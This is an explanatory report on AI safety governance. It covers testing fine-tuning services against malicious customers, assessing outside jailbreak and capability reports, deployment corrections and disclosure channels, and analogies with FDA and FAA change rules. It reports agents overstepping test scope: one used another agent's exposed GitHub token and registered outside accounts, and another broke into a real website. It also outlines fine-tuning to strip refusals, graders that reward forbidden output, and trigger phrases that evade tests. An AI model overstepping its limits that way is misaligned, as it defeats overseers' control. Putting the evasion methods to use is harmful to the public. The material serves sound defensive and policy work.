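The developer should first decide which models and fine-tuning methods customers can use, how many examples and training steps they get, whether they can train with tools, and whether they can fine-tune the same model repeatedly. A skilled internal team should then act as a malicious customer and use everything those limits allow. At a minimum, it should train one version to stop refusing and another for each dangerous field in which the base model is anywhere near a threshold. An API customer has less freedom than the attacker in the gpt-oss study, so this test can cost less than that study's.

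The developer then reruns its threshold tests on these versions. If one crosses a threshold, the service needs the safeguards for that level, even though the base model is still below it. The developer could also offer only supervised fine-tuning, reduce the limits or keep fine-tuning of that model closed to customers. It would need to test again after raising a limit, adding a new method or replacing the base model.

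Once the service is open, the provider has to screen what customers upload. Microsoft says its Azure service automatically stops a training job if the data contains too much harmful content. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the provider also needs to inspect the grader, because the practice tasks can look like ordinary security exercises while the grader rewards something the customer would not be allowed to ask for directly. Reading a sample of the highest-scoring answers during training would show what the model is learning to do.

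Each finished model also needs an automatic test. OpenAI checks fine-tuned models in 13 categories, including hate, self-harm, sexual content, violence and advice on illicit acts, and blocks a model if too many answers fail in any category. Microsoft also completes safety evaluations before a customer can deploy a checkpoint from a paused job, so customers can't avoid the tests by stopping early.

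OpenAI's 13 categories cover harmful content, so they mainly test whether fine-tuning has weakened the model's safeguards. They are not designed to measure whether the model has become better at hacking or biology. A provider should add a short set of dangerous-capability tasks and compare the results with the base model's. It should also ask the fine-tuned model open questions unrelated to the customer's task, to check for emergent misalignment.

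Finally, the provider should start with customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. Microsoft did this with GPT-5, which went from a private preview to access by approval. An early group also lets the provider find out how often its checks block legitimate work. After launch, the provider should monitor how customers use their fine-tuned models, because a trigger phrase or a private code may get past every test before deployment.

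### Cost and false positives

Providers cannot fully assess every customer's model, because an assessment can take weeks and a fine-tuning job may take hours. Automatic tests are affordable. If they cost $50 per model, a provider with 1,000 jobs a month would spend $50,000 on them monthly. OpenAI does not bill customers for the time it spends on safety evaluations, so customers have no reason to avoid them, but the provider has a reason to keep them short. A sensible compromise is to run basic tests on every model and longer ones only for jobs that involve biology, security, powerful tools or a large amount of reinforcement learning.

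False positives are harder to deal with. If the test for each of 13 categories wrongly failed 1% of harmless models, and the errors were independent, the provider would block about 12% of harmless models (1 − 0.99¹³). Malicious customers are also rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are malicious, and a screen catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It would flag 9 malicious jobs and about 200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of flagged jobs would be malicious. People doing legitimate work in biology and security would probably be affected most.

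A flagged customer should therefore be able to appeal to a person. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer complains that OpenAI rejected a training file as unsafe, although the company's own moderation model had flagged none of the examples. This may well have been a false positive, but the files in the GPT-4 experiment also contained only examples that looked harmless, so checking each example separately is not enough. The reviewer has to look at the file as a whole and ask what the customer wants the model for.

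Providers may object that strict checks only send customers to open models, which they can train with far less supervision. The objection is fair if the closed model is no more capable than the open ones. If it is more capable, fine-tuning it could give an attacker something unavailable elsewhere. The developer can measure the difference by applying the same malicious fine-tuning to its own model and the best open model. The gpt-oss study did not include this comparison.

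## Acting on outside reports and incidents

Sometimes new evidence suggests that a developer's last assessment was wrong, even though the developer has changed nothing. An outside tester may get a higher score than the developer did, users may find an ability that nobody tested for, the developer may catch someone misusing the model, or the model may cause a serious incident. A rival's model may also show that a new method works, in which case the developer should try the method on its own models.

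In August 2025, OpenAI assessed GPT-5's hacking ability as similar to that of its earlier models. The security company XBOW then connected GPT-5 to its own agent, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses. *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5’s Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025) reports that GPT-5 performed as expected by itself but doubled the agent's performance. XBOW sells the agent, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a large gain. The claim was still worth checking, because other people with API access could build a similar agent.

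Under the EU code and OpenAI's framework, outside reports and incidents can be a reason for a new assessment, but the developer has to decide whether a particular report is sound.

### Checking a report

A developer can work through a report in five steps:

1. **Reproduce the result.** The developer needs the outsider's prompts, scaffold, token budget, number of attempts and transcripts. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) recommends that reports also state how often the behaviour occurs. Otherwise a failure to reproduce it means little, because a rare behaviour may not appear in a few dozen attempts.
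2. **Look for leaked answers and grading errors.** The agent may have found the solutions online, or the model may have seen them in training. The developer can change the details of some tasks and see whether the score collapses. It should also check by hand a sample of the answers that the grader accepted.
3. **Find out who can use the same configuration.** A result from the public API shows what any customer could do. A result from a test with the safeguards switched off is good evidence of what the model can do, but it does not show that customers can get the same help.
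4. **Compare the result with the last assessment.** The right comparison is with the highest score that the developer allowed for when it released the model, including any safety margin.
5. **Decide.** The developer can close the report, run a light-touch evaluation or begin a full assessment.

An incident usually doesn't come with a score, so the developer has to reconstruct what happened from logs. If someone has misused the model, the developer also needs to find out whether the safeguards failed or the user stayed within what the safeguards allow. The developer should run new safeguard tests if the safeguards failed, and do a new risk analysis if they allowed the harmful use.

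### A worked example

Suppose a model solved 20 of 100 tasks on a hacking test before release, and the capability threshold is 50%. The developer added 15 points in case outsiders were better at elicitation, and released the model assuming nobody would score above 35%. A university now reports a score of 45%, using the public API, its own scaffold and five attempts at each task.

The developer runs the university's scaffold and gets the same score. The transcripts show that the agent found published solutions to six of the tasks it solved, and that the grader accepted wrong answers on three others. The developer removes the six leaked tasks and counts the three wrong answers as failures:

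(45 − 6 − 3) ÷ (100 − 6) = 36 ÷ 94 ≈ 38%.

Any customer could repeat this, and 38% is above the 35% maximum the developer had assumed. Someone else may also do better than the university. Adding the same 15-point allowance to 38% gives 53%, which is over the threshold. Even that allowance looks too small, since the university gained about 18 points over the original score. The developer should begin a full assessment and apply the safeguards for the higher level until the assessment is finished.

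The decision would have been different with other corrected scores.

| Corrected score | With 15 points added | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35% | Close the report |
| 30% | 45% | Record the new score and run a light-touch evaluation |
| 38% | 53% | Begin a full assessment, with stronger safeguards meanwhile |
| 50% or more | 65% or more | Apply the higher level's safeguards at once, or withdraw the model until they are ready |

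Until the checks are complete, the developer has only the university's figure of 45%, which rises to 60% with the allowance. The developer should therefore take some easy precautions on the first day.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The US government learned of their report and on June 12 barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to a person close to the company cited in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

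Anthropic then gave the same tasks to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

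Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding Amazon's report minor, but Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, reached a similar view after Anthropic showed it to her. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), she called the government's response "way out of line" with the research and said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

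The comparison with weaker models was the most important check, and Anthropic had done a version of it by the day of the order. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass. Customers still lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, and when it came back, the new classifier blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

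Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The best argument for acting quickly is that a government may not know at first whether a jailbreak is narrow. A universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests, could have given the public much of Mythos 5's hacking ability. But this argument supports only a short suspension while someone runs the comparison, which did not take long in this case.

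Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with its industry partners. It runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and combines four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

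If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, it gets CJS-0 regardless of the other scores. Otherwise the scores set a minimum level, which the developer can raise but not lower.

The scale measures a jailbreak against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before other tools could find it, would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would now get CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This approach is sensible for deciding which report to handle first. But if all companies' models get better at hacking at the same time, a jailbreak of any one of them will look minor compared with what the other models can do, even though attackers can do more than before. Developers therefore still need fixed capability thresholds.

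### Incidents during tests

Two outside testers reported incidents with OpenAI's models in the summer of 2026. AISI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and another company's models on simulated networks, with live internet access so that the agents could download tools. On July 28, AISI's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI stopped the tests. OpenAI (2026) reports that AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the test's scope, two of them involving Sol. In one of those two, Sol used a GitHub access token that another company's agent had left exposed, and Sol also registered accounts with outside services.

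The other tester, Irregular, had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website.

Ordinary customers did not have these configurations. For instance, AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers and had not told the agents how they could use the internet. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the safeguards on the public service, but better evidence about Sol's tendency to go beyond its instructions, which also matters to customers who connect it to the internet.

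OpenAI promised to review how it arranges outside tests, including internet access, monitoring and the conditions for stopping. The review should make testing safer, but it won't show how often Sol oversteps in normal use. The test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in is more useful for measuring that. Sol often failed it without production safeguards. Once a developer has turned an incident into a repeatable test, it can run that test on every model it still sells.

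According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access to an internal model for long tasks after the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had not caught. OpenAI then used those failures to design new evaluations.

Developers can investigate incidents only if they still have the records. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly so that it can study jailbreaks. If it then deletes the data, it may be unable to investigate misuse that is reported six weeks after it happens.

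### What happens to the live model

The developer has to decide what to do with the live model before it knows whether the report is right. O'Brien and colleagues describe a range of "deployment corrections", from limits on individual users to complete shutdown. The table gives the main options.

| Measure | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit requests per hour | The harm depends on volume, as with disinformation or repeated attacks | One successful attempt may be enough |
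| Remove a feature, such as a tool or fine-tuning | The dangerous ability depends on that feature | Customers' products may stop working |
| Restrict access to vetted users | The ability also has important legitimate uses | Attackers may take over a vetted account |
| Return to an older version | The older version lacks the ability | Customers lose improvements, and the older version may have weaker safeguards |
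| Withdraw the model | Narrower measures would not work | Everyone loses the service |

If the developer has not updated the model since the last assessment, reverting to an older version may not help, because that version may have the same undiscovered ability. The developer should run the outsider's test on the older version before reverting to it.

The choice depends on the strength of the evidence as well as the possible harm. Let p be the probability that the report is right, H the harm that a measure would then prevent, and C the cost of the measure. The measure is worthwhile if

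p × H > C.

Suppose withdrawing a model for a week would cost $20 million and, if the report is right, prevent $100 million of harm. Withdrawal is worthwhile only if the probability that the report is right is above 20%. If restricting one feature would cost $1 million and prevent $50 million of harm, the restriction is worthwhile at any probability above 2%. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, especially the harm, but the calculation shows why a developer can reasonably restrict a feature in response to a weak report and wait for better evidence before withdrawing the whole model.

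O'Brien and colleagues illustrate the choice with two scenarios. In the first, described earlier, a higher request limit makes automated agents usable, and the company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers in critical services. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to bypass a company's filters faster than it can repair them, and obtain instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping the service open to approved customers, but withdraws it completely because the attackers could hack into those customers' accounts.

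A sudden withdrawal can also cause harm, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They recommend that developers reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model and arrange fallbacks for safety-critical customers in advance. The Fable 5 case shows why preparation matters. The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from other customers, so it suspended the model for everyone.

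Developers can restore access in stages too. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then considered each workload separately. A developer could do the same with a public model, one feature or group of customers at a time. Before restoring full access, it should ask an outsider to test the repair on the version customers will get. Outside testers don't always get to check that version. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI updated its safeguards after AISI tested them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

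### Who can report, and how

Outsiders often have nowhere suitable to send a finding. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a specific way to report jailbreaks. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but researchers must first be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's agreement, they need the company's consent to discuss even resolved findings outside the programme.

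Anthropic set up a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 suspension. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Anthropic does not pay for submissions.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. SpaceXAI gives an email address instead. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given clear instructions for a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain such silence, because a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence.

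Even these channels mainly cover safeguard failures. Developers should also accept capability results, because an outsider can get a higher capability score using permitted requests, without finding a jailbreak. They should acknowledge each report, say when they will decide, and explain the decision.

A shared reporting system would help when a flaw affects several companies. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, then built an open-source tool that can send one standard report to several recipients. Only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports when the tool launched in July, according to *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026). The tool can send reports to CERT/CC, which has coordinated the repair of software flaws since 1988. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC's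 experts will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would also grade reports, because developers now grade the severity of jailbreaks in their own products. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and says even his organisation has disputes with them over severity. An independent grader could also have helped the government in June, when it had to judge Amazon's report quickly.

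### Legal protection for testers

Testing for harmful answers can break a provider's terms of service, even if the tester intends to report the results. The provider may then close the tester's account or sue. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators.

In 2022 the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring criminal charges for good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, CyberScoop reports. Companies can still sue, and tests of a model's dangerous abilities may not count as security research. In January 2026 the bug-bounty company HackerOne (2026) introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. Under it, companies authorise good-faith testing and promise legal protection, but testers still have to check whether a developer has adopted it.

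A useful safe harbour would cover capability tests as well as jailbreaks, and would protect testers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits. In return, the developer could require testers to avoid other people's data, stop once they have enough evidence, and keep dangerous details private while it fixes the flaw. The developer should not require testers to prove a finding is serious before they report it, since they usually don't know what score the developer assumed or how close the model was to a threshold.

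## How medical devices and aircraft are re-approved after a change

Makers of medical devices and aircraft also have to decide which changes to an approved product call for a new assessment. Unlike AI developers, they need a government agency's approval for the product itself, and the agency publishes rules on when they must seek approval again. US regulators have refined these rules for decades, sometimes after fatal accidents.

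### The FDA's questions about software changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most moderate-risk devices through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The maker needs a new clearance before it sells a version with a major change in intended use, or with any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker decides whether a change meets either condition. *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), which the FDA still lists as final guidance, gives four questions to ask about a software change. The table applies them to an imaginary program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans.

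| Question | Example | New submission? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity? | A patch to the code that encrypts scans | Probably not |
| Does it only restore the device to the specification that the FDA cleared? | A fix for a bug that skipped the last image in each scan | Probably not |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing protections don't cover, or call for new protections against such harm? | The program starts hiding scans that it considers normal, so a doctor may never see a stroke it missed | Probably yes |
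| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | Retraining raises the share of strokes detected from 88% to 94% | Probably yes |

The retrained program needs a new submission even though it is better, because the FDA counts significant improvements as well as significant declines. This makes sense for a trained model, which can improve on average while getting worse for some patients.

If a maker's analysis shows that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker has to submit the change for review even if every routine test goes well. It therefore can't clear a risky change with tests that were never designed to detect the new risk. OpenAI's GPT-4o update shows why this matters, because it passed its launch tests but was sycophantic. A maker that decided not to submit a change also has to reconsider if a test gives an unexpected result.

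The maker compares each new version with the "original device", usually the version the FDA most recently cleared. Suppose five updates each lower the stroke program's detection rate by half a percentage point. Each drop looks minor compared with the previous version, but the fifth version is 2.5 points worse than the one the FDA cleared. Once the combined effect could be significant, the maker must make a new submission, which should also describe the earlier changes that did not need their own. A device can still change a lot over several clearances, but the FDA examines it at each one.

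The FDA also accepts that makers often cannot calculate how likely a software failure is, because software faults appear whenever the conditions for them arise, not at random. A maker that cannot estimate the probability of harm should judge the risk by severity alone. If a maker decides not to submit the change for review, it must document the change and keep records that FDA investigators can demand to see.

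### Approving changes in advance

Under these rules, a maker that retrains an AI device's model every few months might need a new clearance each time. In 2019 the FDA proposed the predetermined change control plan, which would let a maker get planned changes approved along with the device. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A change that follows an approved plan needs no new submission.

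The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). It keeps the three parts that the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes in detail. Suppose the maker of the stroke program expects hospitals to buy a new type of scanner:

- In the description of modifications, the maker lists the specific changes it plans and the performance it expects. Here it would plan to retrain the model on images from the new scanner, and promise that the program will still detect at least 88% of strokes.
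- In the modification protocol, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, with pass marks set in advance. It might require the program to detect 88% of strokes on each type of scanner, using scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.
- In the impact assessment, it weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and shows how the tests control the risks. An obvious risk is that the program improves on the new scanner and gets worse on the old one, which is why the protocol tests both.

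If the retrained program detects only 86% of strokes, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Ignoring the plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA could seek a court order or seize the product. The plan covers only the changes it lists. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that such a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

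Section 515C also prevents unreviewed versions of a device from becoming the standard for comparison. A maker that claims its device is equivalent to one with a plan must compare it with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan. The FDA recommends that public documents summarise the planned changes, tests and pass marks, and that users be told in the labelling that updates may change how the device performs.

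One device with such a plan is Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update under the plan. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly rules out). No patient's data could appear in both the training and the test sets. The developers also checked that the new version performed no worse than the previous one for subgroups of patients.

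Few makers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%, had one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices, or 16.7%. If both counts were right, only 15 of the other 626 devices would have had a plan, so the two studies probably identified devices or plans differently. Either way, there is little experience of how well the plans work. The researchers who found the lower share called the low use a possible missed opportunity, and could not identify why so few makers used the plans.

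A plan for changes also does not cover a device that performs worse over time while its software stays the same, for instance because a hospital starts treating different patients. *AEGIS* points out that this gradual decline is not a reportable event, so it never reaches the FDA's adverse event database. A rule that applies only when the maker changes something therefore needs to be combined with monitoring.

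The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices. A "substantial modification" normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law. Changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment are exempt. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the act does not specify how detailed the definition has to be, so a provider might try to write one that covers almost any update. General-purpose models fall under the separate triggers in the EU code of practice.

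### Old aircraft designs and new standards

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. *Changes to Type Certificates*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), defines a design change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operation or anything else that affects airworthiness, and as major otherwise. Before sending the FAA any data, the manufacturer can approve a minor change by a method agreed with the agency. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply the data and show that the change and every area it affects meet the safety requirements.

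Which edition of the requirements applies is a separate matter, because safety standards get stricter over time and aircraft designs can stay in production for half a century. The changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, settles this. Normally the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The manufacturer can use older standards in three situations:

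- The FAA finds that the change is not significant.
- The area in question is not affected by the change.
- Meeting the current standard would add little to safety or would be impractical.

The FAA judges whether a change is significant by considering it together with all relevant earlier changes to the design. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the manufacturer needs a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole design again.

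Regulators introduced the rule in 2000 because manufacturers were designing fewer completely new aircraft and repeatedly changing old ones, according to the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*. A 2013 FAA notice with the same title adds that the small changes had accumulated into significant differences from the original product. It also explains that the aim is to evaluate a change and its effects, not to certify the entire aircraft again.

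Changes to flight software also require a change impact analysis. Under DO-178C, an industry standard that the FAA accepts, engineers work out which parts of the program a change affects. They trace the requirements that depend on the altered code, follow the data through the program, and check whether the timing has changed. They then retest all the affected parts. For example, if they alter a routine that reads airspeed, they retest every function that uses airspeed.

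Engineers can trace the effects of a change to a device or aircraft because they record the links between each requirement, the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Nobody can trace the effects of a change to a neural network's weights in the same way, so AI developers have to rely much more on testing the finished model. They could still trace changes to the software around the model. For example, a developer that changes a memory system can list every product that uses it and retest the agents in each one.

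### How MCAS gained authority on the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when safety documents are not updated after a system changes. The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff after an 18-month investigation.

The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing applied for an amendment to the existing type certificate. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to rise in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser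 on the tail.

MCAS originally worked only at higher speeds, in conditions that airliners do not normally meet, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. Boeing redesigned MCAS to work at those speeds too, and to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, later found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans to describe the expanded system. Boeing also had not updated some supporting documents, including the preliminary system safety assessment. Anyone at the FAA who relied on those documents would have been judging a much weaker system than the one on the aircraft.

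The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes several other ways in which the FAA lost sight of the change:

- In 2013 Boeing employees decided to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. One email warned that if they emphasised it as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact".
- Boeing's managers approved the redesign on the morning of March 30, 2016. About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official did not know about the redesign and agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew.
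- The FAA had planned to approve two safety analyses related to MCAS itself. It handed both approvals to Boeing in the last months before certification. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the aircraft.
- The FAA and Boeing produced 88 "issue papers" on particular features of the MAX, but none specifically on MCAS.

Boeing's engineers had noticed some of the dangers. In 2015 Boeing recorded that an unwanted MCAS activation could be catastrophic if the pilot took more than ten seconds to react, but it never told the FAA. Later that year, a Boeing employee with authority to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor measuring the wing's angle to the oncoming air. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors, could move the stabiliser only once per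 activation, and switched off when the pilot pulled back on the controls. Because the designs differed, experience with the tanker was no evidence that the version on the MAX was safe.

On October 29, 2018, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push down the nose of a Lion Air plane more than 20 times, and it crashed into the Java Sea. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in similar circumstances on March 10, 2019. The two accidents killed all 346 people on board.

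Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range many times, and that FAA staff had observed the expanded system in flight tests. The committee agreed that some communications had mentioned the wider range. Even by Boeing's account, telling some officials about the change did not lead anyone to reopen the safety assessment. In a draft review after the Lion Air crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had provided but no breach of FAA regulations.

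The changed product rule would not have caught this mistake, because Boeing redesigned MCAS while the MAX was still awaiting approval. The assessment was already out of date when the aircraft entered service. AI developers run the same risk if they change a model between its last tests and its launch, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What US law changed afterwards

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* describes its main measures. The act promotes formal systems for managing safety risks and requires the FAA to update its requirements on how pilots interact with cockpit systems. It prohibits undue pressure on company employees who do certification work for the FAA. It also repeals two 2018 provisions that directed the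 agency to speed up certification, partly by delegating as much as possible.

Section 105 addresses the way MCAS escaped attention by requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can alter the flight path without a command from the pilots. The FAA has published a proposed rule in the Federal Register to implement parts of this section. A separate rule from the FAA (2024) made the requirements for system safety assessments more comprehensive and consistent, partly to reduce the risks of new technology in flight controls.

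Reform of the changed product rule has been slower. Section 117 of the act called for a review, and five and a half years later the Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee was still making recommendations in its *Addendum to Final Report* (2026). Under the current rule, whether a manufacturer needs a new type certificate depends on how extensive the "proposed change" is, so a manufacturer can make a long series of changes without any one of them requiring a new certificate. The committee recommends that the FAA instead compare the resulting product with a "reference type design". The effect would depend on which design serves as the reference, since comparison with a recent one would leave out most of the accumulated change.

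The committee also recommends defining certification assumptions more clearly and using a repeatable method to identify every area that a change affects, both of which are obviously needed after MCAS.

### What AI developers can borrow

Advance approval is the most useful idea, because the developer has to choose its tests and pass marks before it sees the results. A developer with a launch date and a disappointing score will be tempted to decide that the test was too strict. If it has committed to a pass mark, it must either hold back the update or admit that it is changing the pass mark.

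Both industries also compare a changed product with an approved one and consider the combined effect of the changes in between. An AI developer that keeps a fixed baseline version can already make this comparison. It could also follow the FDA by listing, in each full assessment, all the smaller updates since the previous full assessment.

Aviation also tests whether the assumptions behind an approval are still valid, a check that deserves more attention in AI. For example, opening the hypothetical coding model to the public broke the assumption that only known companies would use it. A system card could list such assumptions alongside the tested configuration, so that even staff who had never run a capability test could recognise when a change broke one.

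The 737 MAX case suggests that the company should have a similar internal check. If a component gains authority, for example when an agent that could only prepare payments can now send them, the team responsible should have to update the safety case before the change goes ahead. Boeing's defence shows that telling colleagues about the change is not enough.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A medical device has a narrow intended use. For the stroke program, doctors can establish the right answer for each scan, and the maker can say exactly what an acceptable update looks like. Nobody can list everything that people will do with a general-purpose model, so no set of pass marks covers all its uses. The difference is smaller for dangerous capabilities. Whether a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon is a fairly narrow question, and a developer can set a pass mark for it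 in advance. The result is still less reliable than a score for detecting strokes, because better elicitation may later reveal more ability.

How aircraft fail is also much better understood than how AI models fail. Years before the crashes, for example, a Boeing employee asked about the danger from a single faulty sensor. AI developers keep finding failures that nobody anticipated, such as emergent misalignment. Some users also try to make a model do harm, whereas few patients try to deceive a brain scanner.

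No US or EU agency has to approve a frontier model before release or after an update. Like AI developers, device makers first decide for themselves whether a change matters, but they follow detailed FDA guidance and may have to show their records to an investigator. Having a regulator does not guarantee independent review, since the FAA had full power to examine MCAS on the 737 MAX but delegated the work to Boeing.

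Some researchers want AI regulation to follow medical regulation anyway. In a 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop drew on the FDA's oversight to propose approval gates for large AI models, where developers would have to prove their models are safe. They also wanted regulators to keep evaluating models throughout their lifecycle.

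In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell warned that simply copying the FDA's approval process would suit AI badly, because the product being approved is hard to define, experts are deeply uncertain about the possible harms, and many companies shape a model between training and use. They did not reject approval altogether, and thought that better testing methods and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could overcome some of these problems.

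The FDA has little experience with generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, but apparently none that uses generative AI. Some people argue that generative AI devices need an entirely new framework, perhaps one that treats them more like doctors than equipment. Others think the FDA's existing powers are flexible enough for AI devices in general.

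Carpenter and Ezell's objections are strong reasons not to copy the whole licensing system, but they matter less for the rules on changes. A developer can fix its pass marks in advance, keep a stable baseline and record its assumptions without waiting for a regulator. But it cannot by itself provide a body with the power to object when it rewrites the plan. Until such a body exists, the best substitute is to publish the plan before the update, so that outsiders can see whether the developer followed it.

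## How much to retest when releases are frequent

Frontier developers now release models so often that a full assessment of one may still be in progress when the next is ready. The table gives the average gap between releases. The dates come from the research organisation Epoch AI, Anthropic's system cards and, for the newest models, Willison's blog (2026).

| Company | Releases counted | Period | Average gap |
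|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro | March 2025 to February 2026 | 108 days |
| Anthropic | Six, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | February to November 2025 | 55 days |
| OpenAI | Six, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | August 2025 to April 2026 | 52 days |
| Anthropic | Twelve, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5.2 | February to November 2026 | 25 days |

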